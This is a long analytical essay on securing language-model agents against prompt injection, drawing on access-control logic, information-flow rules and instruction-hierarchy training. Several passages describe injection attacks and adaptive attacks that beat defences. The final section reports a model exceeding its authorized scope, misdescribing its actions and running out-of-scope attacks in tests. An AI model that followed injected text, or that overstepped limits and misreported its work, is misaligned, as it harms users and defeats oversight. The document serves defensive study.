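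His doubt about monitoring applies most strongly when someone has to judge an agent's reasons. It applies less to a check on the tool call itself, because code can refuse an order above $100 without knowing why the model proposed it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems lack intentions, the law should judge their behaviour by objective standards and hold responsible the people and companies that design and use them.

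The companies that supply agents respond to pay, reputation and liability, so the economic model of agency describes them much better than it describes the language models inside their agents.

| | Language model | Company that supplies the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden action | user can't see most steps | user can't see how the product handles data |
| Monitoring | logs and checks on tool calls | audits and court orders |
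| Pay | no effect during a task | sales, fees and advertising |
| Reputation | none of its own to protect | can lose customers |
| Liability | nobody can sue it | courts can award damages |

In late November 2026, two Comet users accused Perplexity of this kind of hidden action. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports their claims that the browser kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had turned collection off, and that Perplexity used the data to improve its assistant. They have not proved these claims. If they are right, the data served Perplexity's interests against its users' wishes, and a large damages award could change the company's behaviour.

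### Agents with no interests of their own

The economic model fits the earlier security failures poorly. In the model, hidden action does harm, and bonuses or penalties are needed, only if the shopper's interests differ from the delegator's. The harm in the earlier cases came from outsiders pursuing their own interests, since Copilot gained nothing by sending an employee's files to a stranger and Meta's recovery tool gained nothing by giving away Instagram accounts.

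Outsiders can also corrupt human agents through bribery, which economists have studied. A bribe appeals to the agent's interests, so the delegator can raise the agent's pay or the penalty until taking the bribe is no longer worthwhile. A malicious email offers a language model nothing, so the delegator can't counter it with a better offer.

A closer human comparison is a loyal employee who is fooled by a swindler. Firms guard against this with rules that don't depend on loyalty, such as requiring a phone call to a known number before anyone changes a vendor's bank details. The company that supplies an agent could build in a similar rule, and the threat of liability would give it a reason to. But the rule has to specify which sources may influence which actions, and neither the law of agency nor the theory of incentives provides that specification for a program that reads text from strangers.

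## Access-control logic for a program that reads untrusted text

In the early 1990s, researchers at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation faced a similar problem. A request to read a file could pass through a workstation and several programs before it reached the file server, which had to determine whose request it was and how far to trust each of them. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presented a logic for this, and *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) developed the theory more fully. Writing a language-model agent's request in this logic shows which assumption untrusted text violates, although neither paper deals with language models.

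### "Says" and "speaks for"

Principals in this logic make statements, which can be requests ("delete this file") or claims ("this key belongs to Dora"). The formula "*A* says *s*" means that principal *A* has made statement *s*. People can't make statements to a computer directly, because a keyboard line, a network connection or a cryptographic key has to carry them. Lampson and colleagues call these carriers channels and count them as principals too. When Dora asks a mail service to send a message, the service observes only that a certain channel made the request.

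To attribute the request to Dora, the service must know that the channel speaks for her. The symbol for "speaks for" is ⇒, and it works like this:

if *A* ⇒ *B* and *A* says *s*, then *B* says *s*

Lampson and colleagues explain that "*B* says *s*" means only that the system can proceed as though *B* had said *s*, so the conclusion can hold even if Dora never typed or saw the request.

An access-control list connects statements to actions. Abadi and colleagues write "Dora controls *s*" to mean that if Dora says *s*, the service accepts *s*. If *s* is a request, the service carries it out.

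### From a login to an agent's request

Suppose Dora lets her report agent act for her without limits. Let *C* be her login session and *K* the key with which the agent's code signs its requests. The mail service can then reason as follows:

1. *C* ⇒ Dora. The login server has checked her password, so her session speaks for her.
2. *C* says (*K* ⇒ Dora). Dora has pressed a button in her session to authorize the agent.
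3. *K* ⇒ Dora. This follows from the hand-off rule, under which anyone who speaks for Dora can let another principal speak for her.
4. *K* says "mail the summary to Alice".
5. Dora says "mail the summary to Alice". This follows from lines 3 and 4.
6. Dora controls "mail the summary to Alice". This is an entry in the mail service's access-control list.
7. The service sends the summary.

Suppose one of the sales records contains an instruction to send the summary to Bob, and the model follows it. Line 4 becomes *K* says "mail the summary to Bob". The same reasoning leads to Dora says "mail the summary to Bob", and Dora has permission to write to Bob, so the service sends it. Nobody has forged a signature, and every step is valid. But line 3 is safe only if the agent says nothing that Dora would not say herself, and that assumption fails when the agent follows instructions in a stranger's text.

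Lampson and colleagues defend the hand-off by arguing that *B* could ask *A* to make each statement, with the same effect, provided that *A* is competent and accessible. This defense fails when someone else has steered the agent. Dora would have said no if the agent had asked her whether to write to Bob, but the hand-off let it write without asking.

Abadi and colleagues do not adopt the hand-off as a general axiom, though for a different reason. If *A* is a group, the axiom would let any member admit new members. A service that follows their version can accept hand-offs from only some principals.

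A hand-off can also be limited in scope and time. Lampson and colleagues mention versions of "speaks for" that cover only requests to read, or only requests about one file. They also give each premise a lifetime, and a conclusion lasts only as long as its shortest-lived premise. Both restrictions reduce what a stranger can obtain through the agent, but neither depends on what the agent has read. If the agent opens a malicious page in the first minute of a ten-minute hand-off, it keeps the same authority for the remaining nine.

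### Quoting, and acting for someone

The logic has a more cautious way to describe an agent's request. "*B* quoting *A*", written *B*|*A*, is a compound principal, one built from other principals:

(*B*|*A*) says *s* means *B* says (*A* says *s*)

Lampson and colleagues warn that a quotation doesn't prove that the quoted party said anything, because the party quoting it "could be mistaken or lying". If a service receives (Agent|Dora) says "mail the summary to Bob", this shows only that the agent attributes the request to Dora.

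In prompt injection, the agent often quotes the wrong source. The sales record contained the request, but the agent presented it as Dora's. The correct statement would have been (Agent|Record) says "mail the summary to Bob", and the service would have refused it because no access-control list gives a sales record the right to send mail. But the model reads Dora's instructions and the record in the same context and may not distinguish them.

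A stronger compound principal is "*B* for *A*", which requires proof that *A* has delegated to *B*. In the scheme that Abadi and colleagues describe, the service combines two things:

- a signed certificate in which Dora names the agent as her delegate
- a request in which the agent quotes Dora

It concludes from these that (Agent for Dora) has made the request. The access-control list can name "Agent for Dora" separately from "Dora" and give it different rights. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a file server that refuses to let a workstation known to be malicious read a user's files, even if the user has logged in there. They also describe the reverse, in which a server lets a machine read a program file that its user may only run, because the machine is trusted not to show the file to the user.

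A delegation token with "sub" and "act" fields expresses much the same compound principal. It reduces the access that a mistaken quotation can obtain, but doesn't prevent the mistake. Abadi and colleagues allow for this when they say that *B* may first check that the request is reasonable. In an agent, the obvious component to do this check is the model, but it has read the stranger's text, which could influence its judgment.

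Access-control logics let a principal take on a role with fewer rights, for instance before it runs untrusted software, and the software cannot recover the missing rights on its own. But someone has to choose the role before the software starts. An agent may be reliable at the start of a task and unreliable five minutes later, so a fixed role is likely to be too narrow for the first part or too broad for the second.

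### Rules that lower rights during a task

Kenneth Biba proposed a rule in 1977 that adjusts a program's standing as it runs. Every program and every file has an integrity level, a measure of how far others may rely on it. When a program reads a file, its own level can only stay the same or fall:

new level of program = min(level of program, level of file)

The program may write only to files at or below its current level, which drops whenever it reads text at a lower level. Biba called this a low-water-mark policy because the program's level records the lowest point it has reached. Suppose an agent starts at level 3 and reads a colleague's notes at level 2, then a web page at level 0. It can no longer change a payroll file at level 3 once it has read the notes, and after reading the web page it can't change the notes either.

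A single scale is a crude way to describe people's rights. If one colleague can send mail but not delete files, and another can do the opposite, neither ranks above the other.

Java and Microsoft's .NET, two systems for running programs, adopted an access-control method based on sets of permissions. While a program runs, the computer keeps a stack, a list of the functions that have started but not yet finished. Each function has a fixed set of permissions that depends on where its code came from. Before a sensitive operation, the system checks the stack and proceeds only if every function on it has the necessary permission. In *Stack Inspection* (2002), Fournet and Gordon describe this as a way to accommodate components with different levels of trust, but they find its workings complex and subtle.

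Stack inspection stops one kind of confused deputy. Abadi and Fournet, in *Access Control Based on Execution History* (2003), describe an untrusted program that calls a trusted library's clean-up function to delete the password file. The untrusted program is still on the stack when the library tries to delete the file, so the system refuses.

In their second example, a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file. The plug-in returns the name of the password file and finishes, so it is no longer on the stack when the trusted program deletes that file. Stack inspection therefore allows the deletion. Banerjee and Naumann describe stack inspection as useful for protecting trusted code from untrusted callers, but here the trusted program calls the untrusted code.

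An agent reads text in the same order. A tool fetches a web page and returns it, and then the model chooses what to do next. Stack inspection would check the agent's code but not the page.

Abadi and Fournet proposed to count every piece of code that has run, whether or not it has finished. The system keeps the program's current rights in a variable and updates it whenever another piece of code runs:

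new current rights = old current rights ∩ rights of the code now running

In the second example, the plug-in has no permission to delete files. When the trusted program calls the plug-in, the program loses that permission too, so the attempt to delete the password file fails.

The rule also covers programs that split their work into threads, which run alongside each other. A new thread starts with its parent's current rights. When two threads join, the program keeps only the rights that both still have.

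### The history rule applied to text

Abadi and Fournet assigned rights to code. Although a web page is only data, a model may follow instructions in it much as a computer follows code, so it makes sense to give each passage the rights of whoever wrote it.

Suppose Dora's team shares a mailbox and a folder. Dora may read the team's mail, send mail from its address and delete files in its folder. A colleague may read and send mail but not delete files. The author of a web page has no rights over the mailbox or the folder.

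| The agent reads | Author's rights | Agent's rights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dora's request | read mail, send mail, delete files | read mail, send mail, delete files |
| A message from the colleague | read mail, send mail | read mail, send mail |
| A web page | none | none |
| Another request from Dora | read mail, send mail, delete files | none |

The colleague's message removes the right to delete files because

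{read, send, delete} ∩ {read, send} = {read, send}

The web page removes the other two rights, since the intersection of any set with the empty set is empty. Dora's second request does not restore any rights, because the page is still in the context and could influence how the model carries it out.

The rule makes the order of work matter. If the agent deletes the old files before it opens the colleague's message, and sends its mail before it opens the web page, it can finish every part of the job. If it opens the page first, it can do none of the rest.

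An agent can't avoid the rule by handing the page to a second agent. The second agent would lose its rights when it read the page, and the first would lose its own when it accepted the answer, as when two threads join. Otherwise, any agent could keep its rights by having another read the page and repeat its contents.

The same rule can keep two clients' information separate. Abadi and Fournet describe a program that may use software from either of two companies but not both. Neither company's software has the right to run the other's, so once the program has used one, it cannot use the other. A firm could apply the same rule to documents, so that an agent that has read one supplier's prices cannot open a competitor's.

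Under this rule, the outsider's email in the EchoLeak attack would have left Copilot with no rights. Copilot could still have written an answer for the employee, and the attack used that answer to leak the data. The rule would have stopped the leak only if Microsoft had treated loading an image as an action that requires a right.

### How quickly the rights run out

Most mailboxes contain messages from strangers. The history rule protects the mailbox but makes the agent useless for email, because after opening a newsletter, the agent can't open or answer the next message.

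The problem arises with ordinary software too. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, in *Beyond Stack Inspection* (2007), describe a program that calls an unprivileged function, which only prints "The program has started", and then tries to open a file for writing. The history rule blocks the attempt, although the function had no effect on the file. The program works if the programmer swaps the two lines. They warn that such behaviour could confuse users and make an application unstable.

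Pistoia and colleagues instead check only the code that influenced the operation. Each value has a label listing the permissions of the code that produced it. When the program combines two values, the result gets only the permissions that both labels share. The system also records when a value determines which instructions run. Otherwise, an attacker could choose a file by making the program take one branch instead of another, much like the customer in Rajani and colleagues' example who typed a number. Pistoia and colleagues prove that if an operation passes their check, all the code that influenced it had the necessary permission.

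For a language model, this rule is hard to distinguish from the history rule, because the model computes its output from the whole context. Even a message about lunch might change which tool it calls. Nobody has a practical way to prove that it didn't, so a cautious system has to assume that every passage influenced every later choice. The more precise rule helps only if software keeps some text away from the step that makes the choice, as the research designs CaMeL and Fides do.

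### Restoring rights through endorsement

Endorsement, a deliberate decision to let lower-trust data influence a protected action, is another way to keep the agent useful. Abadi and Fournet provide two forms of it, which they call Accept and Grant.

Accept lets a trusted program recover the rights it lost by calling untrusted code, after the program has checked the result. In Abadi and Fournet's sample code, the program rejects the result, a whole number, if it is negative. Whoever writes the Accept takes responsibility for the check. They regard this as an advantage because auditors know which lines to examine and whom to hold responsible. An administrator can also bar a program from ever recovering certain permissions.

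Grant lets trusted code that runs after less trusted code briefly restore some of its own rights. Under the history rule, a customer's involvement would have left Hardy's compiler with only the customer's rights, so it would have needed Grant to write its statistics. A Grant around the few lines that write to (SYSX)STAT would fix that without exposing the billing records, because the compiler's own code contains the file's name.

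Pistoia and colleagues describe a trusted library that restores its right to write files so that it can write to a log. The log's file name is stored where any caller can change it. An untrusted caller changes the name to the password file's and asks the library to write its log, and the library overwrites the password file. A Tymshare customer did the same thing to the company's compiler.

Endorsement is therefore safe only if an attacker can't trigger it and can't choose what the restored rights act on. Suppose a developer gives an agent a tool called `endorse`, which the model can call when it considers a web page harmless. A malicious page can contain text that leads the model to call `endorse`. The page's author then has, in effect, every right that the call restores, and the history rule provides no protection.

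A safer endorsement for text could be used when, for example, Dora asks her agent to look up a train's arrival time and mail it to Alice.

1. Dora's agent starts a second agent that has no rights to mail or files, and a tool gives it the railway's web page.
2. The second agent returns some text, which should be an arrival time.
3. Ordinary code checks that the text is a time of day, such as 14:35, and discards anything else.
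4. The code passes the time to Dora's agent and leaves the agent's right to send mail in place.
5. Dora's agent mails the time to Alice.

A malicious page could still make Dora's agent send Alice the wrong time, but it could not add Bob as a recipient, because the agent receives only four digits from the page, and four digits can't contain an instruction. This protection works only if the page itself never enters the agent's context. Otherwise, checking the time would not help, because the model could still follow instructions elsewhere on the page.

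A person can also endorse an action. If the agent shows Dora a message and she approves it, the decision to send it is hers, even if the page led the agent to ask. Ordinary code has to show her the actual recipient and text, because if the model writes the question, the page can influence how it describes the message.

Checking the format of a reply isn't always enough. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release, and accepts only "yes" or "no". The reply carries very little information, but it determines whether confidential data leaves the organisation. The author of a railway's page is in a position to provide a fact such as a time of day, but has no right to decide whether the draft can be released.

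### Evidence and authority

Zhou and Zhang generalise this distinction. A document can provide evidence for a choice the user has already permitted, but this gives it no authority to expand that permission. In their example, a user lets an agent send a report to a partner company's contact. The agent learns from a trusted directory that the contact is Alice. A retrieved document contains a request to copy Bob. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory only helps the agent find the permitted recipient. Copying Bob would be a new disclosure, which the user never allowed.

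The older logic can express this with "controls", because its statements include claims as well as requests:

- Directory controls "the partner's contact is Alice"
- Dora controls "mail the summary to the partner's contact"

Together, these let the agent write to Alice. The list has no entry under which the document controls "mail the summary to Bob", so a service that enforces the list will refuse that request.

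This is more permissive than the history rule, which would remove the right to send mail as soon as the agent read a directory entry by someone without that right. It also allows for instructions from other people. Zhou and Zhang suggest that a user could authorize an agent to follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. The manager could choose among those actions but not add to them.

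Code outside the model has to enforce this limit, as with any limit on a task. That code also needs a record of which source each important claim came from.

Untrusted text can still do harm by influencing which permitted action an agent chooses. Suppose Dora lets the agent order paper from any of three approved suppliers. A false price on one supplier's page could win that supplier the order, but it could not make the agent send the money to a fourth company. If Dora had approved only one supplier, one product and one price, the page would have no choice to influence. A user can therefore tolerate strangers' influence over an agent to the extent that the user would accept even the worst choice the grant allows.

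### The case for calling the program a channel

These models support three answers to whether a program that reads untrusted text can be a principal. One is that it should count only as a channel, like a telephone line. People and organisations would hold all the permissions, and the program would carry their requests without adding authority.

Lampson and colleagues observe that one channel can carry many smaller ones, as a network connection carries messages for several programs, and that the smaller channels are no more trustworthy than the one carrying them. A model's context likewise mixes Dora's request with a colleague's message and a web page, so all three authors could use any permission granted to the model. On this view, the only safe course is to grant the model no permissions and have ordinary code decide whose request each tool call represents.

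Lampson and colleagues also show that a component can be useful without being trusted. In their design, untrusted software may search for the certificates that justify a request, because a small, simple program then checks them. A failure in the untrusted software can make the system wrongly refuse a request, but not wrongly grant one. A model could fill the same role, collecting evidence and proposing actions for other code to check.

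An agent differs from a telephone line because it composes the requests it sends. If Dora tells an agent to tidy the team's folder and it deletes 40 files, she named none of those files, and the agent wrote all 40 requests. Calling the agent a channel also leaves it unclear whose channel it is when it runs overnight for a company, and gives an administrator nothing to name in a log or to revoke.

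The logic also allows for unreliable principals. It counts channels as principals, and Lampson and colleagues acknowledge that some channels, such as a network address, are not very secure. Exposure to untrusted text therefore does not disqualify a decision-maker from being a principal, but the logic does support the conclusion that such a program should not speak for its user without restrictions. A language model on its own fits the channel view well, but an agent with an account, a job and an owner needs to be more than a channel.

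### The case for rights that fall as it reads

On another view, the agent is a principal whose rights depend on what it has read. It starts with the rights its task needs, and whenever it reads text written by someone else, it loses any of those rights that the writer lacks.

This addresses the main worry about strangers without requiring anyone to estimate how often the model follows malicious instructions. The system calculates the intersection the same way whether the model does so half the time or one time in a million. This approach also explains why an agent that reads only Dora's instructions can safely hold rights that a web-browsing agent can't.

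The calculation depends on accurate labels, though. If the system labels text by sender, a forwarded email carries the forwarder's rights, even though someone else may have written it. A web page that the company controls may contain comments from the public. A cautious system would give the email and the page the lowest rights of anyone who might have contributed to them, but the agent would then lose its own rights sooner.

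Much of the difficulty also moves to endorsement, where someone must decide in advance, for each useful job, what the agent may learn from untrusted text and which rights it may keep afterwards. This is manageable for train times and invoice totals, but much harder for a request like "deal with whatever is urgent in my inbox", where strangers' messages are supposed to determine what the agent does.

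Lowering an agent's rights also can't undo what it has already done. If it read confidential files before opening a web page, those files are still in its context, and the rule protects them only if it covers every way information can leave.

Even so, this is the best of the three answers for actions that are hard to reverse. Its failures are mostly refusals, which users notice and can work around, whereas an agent that keeps its rights fails by following a stranger's instructions.

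### The case for treating it like an employee

On one view, companies should treat agents like employees who read strangers' messages. Accounts clerks pay invoices and help-desk staff reset passwords, and swindlers fool some of them. Companies still give these employees authority, but they limit what each one can do, check the work and absorb some losses. By the same reasoning, companies should deploy an agent once its error rate is low enough. Developers can measure how often a model follows injected instructions, and can lower that rate through training.

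Under Biba's ring policy, a program may read anything without losing its integrity level because it is trusted to handle bad input correctly. The employee view is similar, but it requires the program to handle bad input correctly most of the time rather than always, and it relies on other controls to limit the damage.

The oldest such control is separation of duties. David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that businesses usually care more about the integrity of their records than about secrecy. According to *Commercial Security*, an introduction that covers their work, they noted the importance of not letting one person carry out a whole function or sequence of functions. For example, one clerk might enter an invoice and another approve the payment, so that a swindler has to fool both.

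How much this helps depends on whether the two clerks make the same mistakes. If *p* is the chance that a false invoice fools the first clerk, and *q* is the chance that it fools the second once it has fooled the first, then

chance of a false payment = *p* × *q*

Suppose each clerk falls for 1% of false invoices. If their mistakes are unrelated, *q* is also 1%, and one false invoice in 10,000 is paid. If two copies of the same model replace the clerks and read the same invoice, *q* could be close to 100%. Nearly one false invoice in 100 would then be paid, so the second copy would add almost no protection.

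The same correlation makes attacks easier to repeat. If 10,000 companies each have a human clerk, and a fraudulent email fools 1% of clerks, it succeeds at about 100 companies. The attacker can't test the email on copies of the clerks first. If all 10,000 companies instead use the same model, and one wording in 100 fools it, an attacker with access to the model can test wordings in private. The attacker should need about 100 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then send only that one to every company.

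The contrast is smaller in practice than in these figures. Models choose some of their words at random, and companies give them different instructions and documents, so an email that works in one office may fail in another. Human mistakes are correlated too, since clerks who took the same training may all miss what it left out. But people differ from one another far more than copies of one program do.

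Separation of duties can still work with agents if the second check relies on different information. An approving agent could see only the supplier's number, the amount and the matching purchase order, not the text of the invoice. Ordinary code or a person could make the comparison instead. *Commercial Security* also points out that businesses can compare their records with physical facts, for instance by counting the stock. A deceptive email can't change how much stock is in the warehouse, even if it fools every agent in the company.

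Liability supports the employee view less than it might seem to. A company will often have to pay for a mistake whether an employee or an agent makes it, but only the employee risks losing a job and so has a reason to hesitate over a strange request. The company's position is also worse when agents' mistakes are correlated. An insurer can cover occasional, unrelated losses from other customers' premiums, but this is harder if the same malicious email fools agents at thousands of customers in one week and they all file claims together.

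The employee view is therefore reasonable for small, easily reversed actions, such as filing messages or drafting replies, where even a thousand mistakes at once would only be a nuisance. For payments or password resets, a low error rate measured on one agent is a poor guide to the losses when someone finds wording that fools every agent.

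## Models trained to rank the sources of their instructions

It is reasonable to treat an agent like an employee who reads mail from strangers only if the agent seldom follows the strangers' instructions. Developers try to ensure this by training the model to rank the sources of its instructions, so that a user's request takes priority over instructions on a web page. How much designers can relax an agent's permissions depends partly on how well this training works.

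### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction, even a stranger's, with full control of the machine. Operating systems dealt with this problem by giving programs different levels of privilege. The researchers wanted a model to assign similar levels of privilege to the messages in its context.

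| Message | Who or what produces it | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| System message | the application's developer | highest |
| User message | the person using the application | medium |
| Model output | the model itself | lower |
| Tool output | websites, files and other programs | lowest |

Under this scheme, the model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the goals and rules in higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to. The model should ignore requests that conflict with the developer's instructions, such as an order to sell a car for $1, or that are unrelated to them, such as a question about fluid dynamics. If it can't proceed while ignoring such a request, it should refuse.

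To teach a model to follow instructions that fit, the researchers used this procedure:

1. A language model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish.
2. It splits the request into separate instructions.
3. The researchers place the instructions at different ranks, for instance by asking for a poem in the system message and for Spanish in the user message.
4. They train the target model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

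"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training a model to answer as if it had never seen instructions that don't fit with higher-priority ones. A second model, rewarded for writing search results that confused the first, produced the training examples for web browsing. This version of the method treats every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore.

The researchers then compared two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, only one of which had trained on these examples. The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, such as injections through tools other than the browser. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of suspicious phrases. Describing the ranking in the system message, without the training, worked much less well.

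The trained model did about as well as the other copy on tests of general ability, but it refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. They left open whether any model could become robust enough for agents that do high-stakes work.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and describes a training method that penalises a model more for serious violations than for minor ones. It compares the ban on tool results overriding safety rules to the "no write up" rule in computer security, which is also part of Biba's policy. But a computer that applies Biba's policy refuses the write, whereas training only makes a violation less likely.

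### The current rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, turns the hierarchy into a chain of command:

1. Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, which no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
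5. Guideline: defaults that the model may drop if the context suggests it.
6. No authority: tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text.

This ranking comes from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions and mention no change to the ranking.

A model should ignore instructions in a web page unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to carry out the security procedures on a company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page so that it also tells readers to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The model is supposed to notice that these steps are odd and ask the user before doing anything.

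The October 2025 revision also clarified that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority, provided this matches what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This is more practical than the 2024 rule, because a programmer who asks an agent to install software usually wants it to follow the software's installation instructions. But the model now has to judge how much authority a page deserves, partly from text that the page's author wrote.

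*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes the intended character and conduct of Anthropic's model Claude, ranks the sources of the model's instructions. It names three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though operators can't remove certain protections for users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information rather than as orders.

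"Principal" here means a party whose instructions count, which differs from its meaning in security. An operator can be one of Claude's principals without having an account on the mail service Claude uses. The mail service may list Claude's service account as a principal, although Claude takes no instructions from that account.

Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment than on a fixed procedure. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, but mostly wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out the appropriate rules itself. This helps in cases nobody foresaw, but makes Claude's response to an unusual email harder to predict.

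### What the labels establish

Both companies' schemes require the model to identify the source of each passage. In OpenAI's scheme, the application assigns each message a role, such as "user" or "tool", and the model can't change it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that correct labelling is therefore a security requirement, because the model has learned to give privileged text more influence. It cites ChatInject, an attack in which a tool result imitates the formatting that marks a higher-ranked message.

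A developer can also mislabel text by accident. OpenAI describes the user role as covering what people type and, as a catch-all, other data the developer wants to supply. If a developer pastes a customer's letter into a user message without marking it as quoted or untrusted, instructions in the letter rank as the user's own.

Even a correct label does not identify the user. The strangers who took over Instagram accounts were the users in their conversations with Meta's assistant. A model that followed the chain of command perfectly would have given their requests the same user-level authority as requests from the accounts' owners.

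A ranking also resolves only conflicts between instructions. If an employee asks a payroll assistant for a colleague's salary and the developer forgot to forbid it, the request conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction. The model might still refuse because the request seems improper, but the ranking doesn't include the company's list of who may see which salary.

### Attacks designed for the defence

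Wallace and colleagues used fixed collections of attacks, whereas a determined attacker changes an attack that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt and showed how weak the defences were. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part in the study.

Their attack software repeatedly wrote malicious texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

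Attackers' reported success rates were originally near zero against most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks raised them above 90% for most. Against prompting defences, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with the adaptive ones.

Training models to resist prompt injection worked no better. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, but the adaptive search succeeded on 96%. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case the team tried, typically because the attacking text was made to look like a system message.

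One successful text claimed that the user's request first required a routine credential check, but the supposed check was to invite an outsider into the company's chat. Any rule that tells a model to follow instructions that fit the user's goal has this weakness, because an attacker can write a harmful instruction that appears to fit.

Attacks beat one of the separate programs that scan text for injections 71% of the time, and the others tested more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider such detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. On some of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

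The study shows that a low attack success rate on a fixed collection of attacks is poor evidence of safety against someone who keeps trying. Its figures don't measure the chance that a single malicious email will work, because the attackers could try many texts, had plenty of computing power, and in some tests saw how confident a detector was, which a real attacker might not see. The team warns against comparing the 12 defences by their rates, and OpenAI's instruction hierarchy was not among them.

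### Rates and repeated attempts

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, which it began releasing in July 2026, show improved resistance to direct prompt injection. In these attacks, the person using the application types the malicious text. An agent working for an honest user faces a greater danger from indirect injections, which arrive in emails and web pages.

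To judge any such result, a reader needs to know how many attempts the attacker had. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 500, this comes to

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

A developer could therefore report the same system as resisting 99.5% of attempts or as failing in 92% of 500-attempt campaigns. An attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 139 attempts.

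The attempts may not be independent, however. Suppose 5% of companies have set up their agents in a way that gives each attempt a 10% chance of success, while attacks on the other 95% never work. The average success rate is still 0.5%. But 500 attempts against one randomly chosen company have only about a 5% chance of producing at least one success, because they almost certainly work if the company is vulnerable and never work otherwise. Sending an identical email 500 times may also achieve little if the model responds similarly each time.

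An attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones. A service that notices the failed attempts and blocks the sender reduces the attacker's chance of success.

Testers face a related limit. If 500 independent attempts all fail, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6%, since

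(1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even this bound covers only attacks like those tested. A rate also depends on which safeguards were running, since a test of the finished product measures the filters, tool restrictions and requests for approval in addition to the training that a test of the model alone would measure.

### Whether better training could close the gap

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it along with the website's own command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Wallace and colleagues cited this solution as a precedent for their hierarchy.

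The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rejects the comparison. In an article that Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* dates to 8 December 2025, the agency warned that prompt injection may be the harder of the two problems. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, the agency's reason is that a language model enforces no real separation between instructions and data.

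NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models "inherently confusable". It advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and to assume that a successful injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

The NCSC's view is a judgment about how these models work, not a proof that every future model will fail. A different design might separate instructions from data more firmly, and Wallace and colleagues proposed looking for one. But anyone who wants to rely on that separation should have to show that it holds, and the results of Nasr and colleagues show that passing a few tests isn't enough.

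### Exceeding a task with no attacker present

A model that ignored all instructions from strangers could still do things its user had not authorized. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended in internal tests to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it inaccurately described what it had done.

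Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A model can treat a missing permission like any other obstacle to finishing the job.

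Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

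In some tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets after the institute had explicitly told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes the model correctly identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning, but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had specifically forbidden it. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The tests show that a model can exceed a limit it understands, but the rates come from security exercises and can't be used to predict how often an office assistant would exceed its instructions.

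OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires a model to keep to the agreed scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI acknowledges there that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

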